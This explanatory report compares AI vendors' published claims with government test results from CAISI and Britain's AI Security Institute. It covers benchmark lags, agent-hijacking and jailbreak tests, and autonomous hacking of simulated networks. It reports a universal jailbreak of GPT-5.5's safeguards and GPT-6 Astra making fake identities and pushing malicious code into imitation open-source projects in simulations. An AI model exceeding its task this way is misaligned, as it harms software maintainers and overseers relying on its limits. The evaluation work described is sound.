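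CAISI then ran its own set of benchmarks. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, and with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the report.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
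| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

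DeepSeek's own report left out the first three benchmarks, and V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on them. On the other six it was never more than five points behind, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four. (CAISI tested V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those.)

CAISI concluded that, by DeepSeek's published scores, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and so about two months behind the frontier. In CAISI's own tests, V4 was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

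#### Why did the two software tests disagree?

SWE-Bench Verified consists of real faults in 12 public software projects. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, gives a model a working program to rewrite in another programming language, then runs hidden tests on the result. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the private one.

V4's drop from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench is poor evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers, although contaminated training data could explain it. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%.

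SWE-Bench Verified may have become too easy to separate good models from the best ones. The four models in CAISI's report scored between 73% and 81% on it, but between 41% and 78% on PortBench. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark, so a model can fall behind on a public test if the tasks are hard enough.

The PortBench gap is also imprecise. A later CAISI report gives V4's score a standard error of 5.4 points. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 was about four points, the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 29 points. The five-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified could be due to chance.

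### From test scores to months

CAISI combined its benchmarks using a method based on item response theory, which education researchers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability.

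CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time, but if V4 would solve it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99% of the time. A large difference in ability can look small on an easy benchmark, which is why the mathematics scores in the table are so close.

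CAISI estimated how many months V4 lagged behind American models by comparing it with earlier ones and their release dates. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out in February 2026, about six months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 scored near V4's 800, American models were gaining roughly 33 points a month. The 28-point margin of error on V4's score would then be equal to less than a month of progress.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Calculating a single ability score means assuming that models differ only in overall ability, but V4 was better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at hacking. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas: hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In three of them, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 badly on at least one test. If CAISI had given more weight to science and mathematics, the lag would have been shorter. It is reasonable to consider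 V4 equal to Opus 4.6 for help with mathematics problems, but not for rewriting a company's software.

### GLM-5.2

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. CAISI had run a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, and the matching scores suggested that compression had done little harm to the model's performance.

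Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Z.ai also placed the model's capability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar amounts of text. But CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
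| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% |

GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a gap too large to be due to chance. Because that benchmark is public, the case against Z.ai's second claim doesn't depend on a secret test.

Small changes in the test could have reversed the two models' order on mathematics. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which asks the model for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence level. Scores on these benchmarks were 5–10% lower without it, which is more than the gap between the two models.

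#### Security tests without a vendor's figure

Z.ai published no scores for hacking ability, security or safeguards, so CAISI had no company figures to check in those areas and produced the first ones.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or other material that the model reads while working for a user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks had some success. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these new attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American models.

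GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that result. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser component and stated no malicious purpose.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own computer. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but customers of Z.ai's online service could see different results. CAISI also noted that people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's figures measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

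### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, before making its weights public. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes re-tested the model, though the way it was hosted limited which tests they ran. Their report mentions no attempt to reproduce Moonshot's scores.

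ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

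The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

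The American models ran these tests with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The GLM-5.2 result also shows roughly how much a score can change between tests. In its own report earlier that month, CAISI scored the model at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report gave 24% and did not explain the change. A difference that small does not affect the comparison with the leading American models, but it would matter to a developer claiming a two-point lead over a rival.

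### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of the centre's publications. Z.ai reported in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for building cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's ExploitBench figure for the model as 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

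This time, outside evidence mostly supported the developer. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a report on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That closely matches Z.ai's claim, although the institute and the company may have used different tests.

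The private testing firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai's claims about ordinary coding also had some outside support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second in FrontierSWE, an independent ranking.

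### How far behind were the Chinese models?

The eight-month figure was an estimate for one model in one month, and later figures are mostly lower. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and put it four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with an earlier gap of six to ten months. It also found DeepSeek V4 level with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on 70 short hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

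| Model | Whose scores | Subject | Level with | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's, as interpreted by CAISI | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five areas combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, reported in The Decoder | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four areas combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
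| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The two agencies agree well on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. This makes CAISI's methods somewhat more credible, because the British institute has less reason to make American models look good.

CAISI's two combined figures suggest that the lag shrank from eight months to six between spring and summer, but the individual benchmark scores give less support for that. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on eight of the same benchmarks, and on seven of them their scores were within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking challenges. CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks between the two reports. It dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added ExploitBench. Some of the apparent catching up may come from that change.

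Other estimates of the lag vary as widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months in a report translated in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, suggested it might be only 3 to 6 months in a letter to the Commerce Department, which criticised the department's AI testing centre for publishing too little about Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Scores on tasks like a buyer's own are more useful to that buyer than a lag in months.

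The think tank also wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI has been much slower when it tests thoroughly. It took 22 days to complete its GLM-5.2 assessment and another nine to publish it. The Kimi K3 report took a week, but it covered only hacking, and CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

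### Objections to CAISI's tests

#### Nobody outside can check the private tests

Because PortBench is private, DeepSeek can't check it for faulty tasks or unfair scoring rules. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description. Meanwhile, outsiders can repeat CAISI's tests on the public benchmarks, including the hacking challenges on which V4 did badly.

Private tests also make it easy to choose which results to publish after seeing them. An agency that wanted to embarrass DeepSeek could run 30 benchmarks and publish the ten worst. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. That is the right precaution, but the report doesn't cite any public record of the commitment, so readers have to trust CAISI. CAISI could remove the doubt by publishing a dated list of its benchmarks before the next model comes out.

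Developers' private tests deserve the same suspicion. Z.ai advertised a 50% improvement for GLM-5.3 on its in-house Code Bench, which outsiders can't check either.

Chinese models do not always do worse on private tests. A security blog post, *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a private test based on vulnerabilities the bloggers had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. The result is a counterexample to an April 2026 White House memorandum, which argued that foreign models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) only appear comparable on "select benchmarks". But it is one test by people with no official standing, and readers can't check it any more than they can check PortBench.

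#### The scaffold and the budget affect the score

On the software and hacking tests, a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Its score depends on how much text it is allowed to process and on the scaffold, the software that gives it those tools. CAISI gave every model the same text limit and a simple standard scaffold. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and text limit.

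CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including text it has seen before, counts as 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, but rereads its notes so often that its total reading comes to 20 million. It has used

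200,000 + (0.23 × 400,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 692,000

weighted tokens, out of the million that CAISI allows on PortBench. More than half of that went on the small charge for total reading. A model that takes many short steps could therefore run out sooner than one that takes a few long ones.

Giving each model the same budget makes the comparison consistent but ignores price. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A customer with a fixed amount of money could often let V4 work for longer. Some of the gaps with expensive American models might be smaller in an equal-cost test, but CAISI has not published one.

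Reproducing the developer's GPQA-Diamond score doesn't answer this objection. GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple-choice, and a model can answer them without a scaffold, so the check could reveal a badly installed model but not an unhelpful scaffold. CAISI could better address the objection by reproducing a developer's score on an agent test such as SWE-Bench Verified, using the developer's own scaffold and budget, then rerunning the test with CAISI's standard ones. The difference would show how much CAISI's setup lowers each model's score.

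#### The agency also promotes American AI

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win. When the first DeepSeek results came out, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards as part of the centre's current mission. The centre is also the government's main point of contact for the AI industry.

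The conflict of interest is real, but the published results don't look like propaganda, and Lutnick's summary was much cruder than the measurements. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model, that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, and that all the publicly known hijacking attacks failed against GLM-5.2.

The centre's choice of what to publish is harder to defend. Its first two reports measured how often Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results. Khanna objected in August that the centre was no longer publishing this work. He argues that the agency has told the public too little about the faults of Chinese models, which is almost the opposite of the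 charge that it exaggerates them.

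## What has the UK AI Security Institute found when checking developers' safety claims?

CAISI could download most of the Chinese models it tested, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore tests those models with the developers' cooperation, often before release. It mainly checks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it keeps to its assigned task. The institute's results strongly support OpenAI's warning that its newest models are dangerously capable at hacking, but give much less support to claims that the models have strong safeguards or keep to their tasks.

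### The joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024 the institute and its American counterpart, the forerunner of CAISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not publish their technical report until 19 November, so customers could not see the governments' findings for the first four weeks.

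The tests were less of a joint effort than the announcement suggested. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of biology, hacking, software and safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). For biology they shared only the American results, so readers cannot check those against British ones.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered the findings alarming. It reported that the model could match human experts on some biology research tasks when given specialist software, and that both the biology and safeguard results revealed "significant shortcomings". The American team used a language model to grade the safeguard tests, so its results depend partly on how accurately that grader identified harmful answers.

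These tests mostly produced new information rather than checking Anthropic's published scores, because the institutes were looking for dangers. A finding that safeguards can fail does not confirm or refute a benchmark result. The two institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

### Two sets of hacking scores for GPT-5.5

OpenAI and the institute both tested GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges in spring 2026, and OpenAI reported a score 25 percentage points higher than the institute's. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* gives the figures from OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The institute's figures come from gentic.news.

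| Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking challenges | 88.2% | 96.3% | 3.5 times |
| The institute's expert-level challenges | 52.4% | 71.4% | 2.3 times |

The gap between the two scores is poor evidence that OpenAI inflated its own, because the institute's figure covers only expert-level tasks. The last column uses the odds from CAISI's method, which make improvements on easy and hard tests easier to compare. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than its predecessor on both the institute's tasks and OpenAI's, but neither score can confirm the other.

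### A jailbreak that worked on every request

More worryingly, when the institute's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious hacking request on a list OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

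OpenAI had chosen the requests itself, so they were ones its safeguards were meant to stop. The testers' success proves that the safeguards could fail completely. It doesn't show how often ordinary criminals would get past them, because the testers were specialists working with OpenAI's help. That depends on how many hours of skilled work an attack takes and whether OpenAI notices it in time.

For its next generation of models, OpenAI reported much stronger protection. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a vendor-reported figure on the vendor's own test, and it is an average, whereas an attacker needs only one success. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

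1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one may resist all similar ones. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. Even so, a model with a high average refusal rate can still fail in the way the institute found in GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a programme in which internal and outside testers searched for jailbreaks and the company fixed what they found. OpenAI then re-ran attacks from earlier rounds to check that the fixes still worked and Astra resisted them. Because re-running old attacks gives little information about undiscovered ones, OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

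### Does GPT-6 Astra stay within its task?

OpenAI also claimed that, when nobody is trying to misuse it, GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

In 29.2% of the institute's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into imitation open-source projects, but touched no real systems. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such violations with OpenAI's description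 of a careful model that respects the limits of its tasks.

The two findings can both be true. OpenAI's claim compares Astra with Sol, so refuting it would require Sol's rate in the same simulations, not just Astra's 29.2%. A model can also behave well in routine coding and badly in less familiar situations. But the institute's result does rule out the stronger claim that users can rely on Astra to stay within its task.

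OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and another on its tests of how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI publishes the card, so readers see the institute's work as OpenAI presents it. The institute itself published its largest hacking test of Astra.

### The simulated networks before Zero Energy

The institute tests whether models can carry out multi-step hacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that the institute later used on Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten according to gentic.news, and three of ten according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.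 Ten attempts are too few for either figure to show a difference in ability between the two models.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. By then The Last Ones, with its weak defences and planted entry point, had become a poor test of the best models.

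### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, along with a technical report by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for attacks, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The institute did not deliberately build in a route through these defences.

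The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that they had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. The institute gave them that goal but no instructions for reaching it.

| Model | OpenAI's hacking rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
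|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

News reports focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared the five-hour attack with the five months it took to build the network. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack Zero Energy too.

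The institute was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had done this in the institute's earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

#### Did the result support the "Critical" rating?

"Critical" is the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

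Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level, but at release it stated that the model met the threshold. According to Gooding, OpenAI's announcement included a perfect score on ExploitBench and previously unknown flaws that the model had found by itself in browser and operating system targets. That evidence concerns the first route to the rating. Zero Energy tested the second, and the institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating for both Astra models.

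Sol's failures also fit OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below the two Astra models, and Sol did worse than both on the institute's range.

How well Zero Energy supports the rating depends on whether it counts as a hardened target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing firm Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on *fully* hardened ones. Zero Energy was better protected than the institute's earlier ranges, but it wasn't fully hardened. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The machines also had only the security updates available before September 2026, while the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

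The result is therefore good evidence that the models can plan and complete a new attack on a reasonably well-defended network. It is weaker evidence that they could do so against the best-defended organisations, though OpenAI's definition doesn't clearly require them to.

#### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The institute compares this to an attack by someone who already has a foothold in the network. The runs therefore show what the models can do once inside the network, but give little evidence of whether they could have broken in. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

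The range also had no security staff, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would have given a real security team time to intervene. Irregular's tests suggest that this omission matters, because GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than the older Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), a skill that Zero Energy did not require.

Other differences from a real company may have made the test harder in some ways and easier in others. Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, any of which might have offered an easier way in. But it was also small, so the models had less to search. The models had no internet access. The institute expects that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human partner could improve the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling".

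The National Cyber Security Centre treated the finding as a reason for organisations to reassess their defences. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That advice is sensible despite the limits of the test, because companies can't assume attackers will always start outside the network or that someone will be monitoring it at night.

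### A dangerous model and a safe product

One success can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The institute noted that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger text budget or different prompts, so it confirmed Sol's lower rating less firmly than the Critical ratings. Similarly, a working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a hole, but testers who find no jailbreak may have missed one that was too hard to find in the time they had.

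The confirmed rating is an unusual safety claim because when OpenAI calls a model Critical, it both warns the public and advertises how powerful the model is. Outside confirmation is useful because a company could exaggerate a danger to impress customers or play it down to avoid restrictions.

In Zero Energy, the institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so it did not test whether the product OpenAI sells is safe. The institute wrote that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. To check that claim, the institute would have to attack the released version with all its protections on. It would also have to test a second version that refuses fewer hacking requests, which OpenAI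 offers to approved security specialists under monitoring.

### What outsiders cannot check

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before the model's release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the system card, which rated the model Critical, on 17 November. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI already knew the institute's results when it chose the rating. If it did, the two judgments are not fully independent. The case is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had published that model's rating by 3 September.

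Outside laboratories cannot repeat the institute's test because the public cannot use either Astra model with its safeguards switched off. They could repeat some of CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4. Readers therefore have to trust the institute's account, though the institute lists many faults in its own test, which is some reason to trust it.

It is also hard to know what the institute has found but not published. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023. When Raconteur profiled the institute, it had tested several models but published performance results for only two, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Withholding some results may protect the public, since a detailed account of a broken safeguard could help attackers. But outsiders then cannot calculate how often the institute's tests support developers' safety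 claims, or tell whether the published cases are unusually reassuring or alarming.

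## How often did vendors' figures hold up?

Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from the records of the AI Security Institute and some other agencies. Most government tests measured something for which the vendor had published no figure. Readers can therefore compare only about a dozen vendor claims with a public measurement.

### The claims that a measurement can check

A claim counts as comparable if the vendor made it independently of the government's test and somebody measured the same ability in the same product. Each claim has one row in the table below, even if it covers several scores or products. Advertisements that quote a government result, such as a high rank in NIST's face recognition tests, don't count, because they will almost always match it.

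"Reproduced" means an agency repeated the vendor's test and got about the same number. For example, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compiles vendors' scores, lists DeepSeek's figure for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond as 90.1%, and CAISI measured 90%. "Supported" means the agency found a different kind of evidence that agreed with the claim. Some claims are true only under narrower conditions, such as on material the vendor chose or in good light. "Contradicted" means the result conflicts with what an ordinary customer would take the claim to mean.

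| Vendor's claim | Result | Who measured it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond | 90% | CAISI | Reproduced |
| GLM-5.2's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 | Matching scores | CAISI | Reproduced |
| GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model on standard coding tests | Probably true | CAISI | Supported |
| GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results at building cyberattacks | More than twice as good at writing attack code | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Supported |
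| GPT-6 Astra has "Critical" hacking ability | Beat a defended test network in 11 of 11 completed runs | AI Security Institute | Supported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro is about two months behind the frontier (implied by its published scores) | About eight months behind | CAISI | True only under narrower conditions |
| GLM-5.2 is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Level with Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics, below Opus 4.6 at rewriting programs | CAISI | True only under narrower conditions |
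| Nine spoof detectors reject 1% of genuine users | Six met this in office light, none in near darkness | Homeland Security and SAIC | True only under narrower conditions |
| Seven eye-screening systems' in-house results | Lower, with sensitivity of 51–86% | Researchers using US veterans' photographs | True only under narrower conditions |
| IntelliVision is among the most accurate on the market | Not in the top 100 | NIST | Contradicted |
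| IntelliVision has "zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | NIST | Contradicted |
| GPT-5.5 solves 96.3% of OpenAI's hacking challenges | 71.4% of different, expert-level tasks | AI Security Institute | No comparable claim |
| GPT-6 Astra keeps to its task better than Sol | Supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations, with no figure for Sol | AI Security Institute | No comparable claim |
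| No accuracy figure cited for Cognitec's police software | Found 91.9% of people at a threshold of 0.9 | National Physical Laboratory | No comparable claim |
| Workado's detector is 98.3% accurate | That figure came from tests on academic text; at best 74.5% on other text | Students who built the model, cited by the FTC | True only under narrower conditions |
| Evolv's scanner detects all weapons | Detected 58% of knives | A university sports-security centre | Contradicted |

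Re-tests checked 11 comparable claims. Five held up, four were true only under narrower conditions, and NIST's results contradicted two, both from IntelliVision. The count excludes the last two rows because they concern FTC cases where someone other than a public body did the measuring. The eye-screening row is a borderline inclusion because it comes from a research project, not an official test.

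The share of claims that held up depends heavily on how they are counted. Two rows together cover 16 unnamed products. If each product had its own row, the share would fall from 45% to 20%.

The three reproduced scores were also among the easier ones to reproduce, because they come from tests with short, fixed answers. CAISI reported no attempt to reproduce a score from an agent test, where the scaffold and budget affect the score much more.

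### Why no failure rate follows

How an agency selects products can determine the failure rate it finds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 products on a market have inflated figures. An enforcement agency that follows up suspicions might investigate 60 products, 50 of them with inflated figures, and find a failure rate of 83%. A voluntary test might attract 310 products, 10 of them with inflated figures, giving a failure rate of 3%. The true rate is 10%, and averaging the two results would not give that figure.

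The FTC investigated Workado and Evolv because it had reason to doubt their claims, so those cases are weak evidence about the typical seller of AI detectors or weapon scanners.

Like the voluntary test, the London eye-screening study covered only companies that chose to take part. OT's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) quotes the study's lead researcher, Alicja Rudnicka, as saying that "these AI systems are safe for use in the NHS". Her statement applies to the eight systems tested, and the 17 companies that stayed away may have had weaker products. Cleland and colleagues recommend publishing a list of everyone invited and their responses, so that readers can at least see how many declined.

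The Department of Homeland Security measured 16 face matchers in 2024 but withheld the vendors' names, so readers can't compare the results with any figures the vendors advertised, some of which may have been accurate. Other tests lack a vendor's claim to compare with the result, as with the joint hacking assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

A useful estimate has to count every product or study in a defined group, including the ones that did well. Medical researchers and people who track AI benchmarks have come closest to doing this.

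### Medical AI at new hospitals

Developers of medical AI often test a program twice. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere. The internal result resembles a vendor's figure, and the external result indicates how the program might perform at a new hospital.

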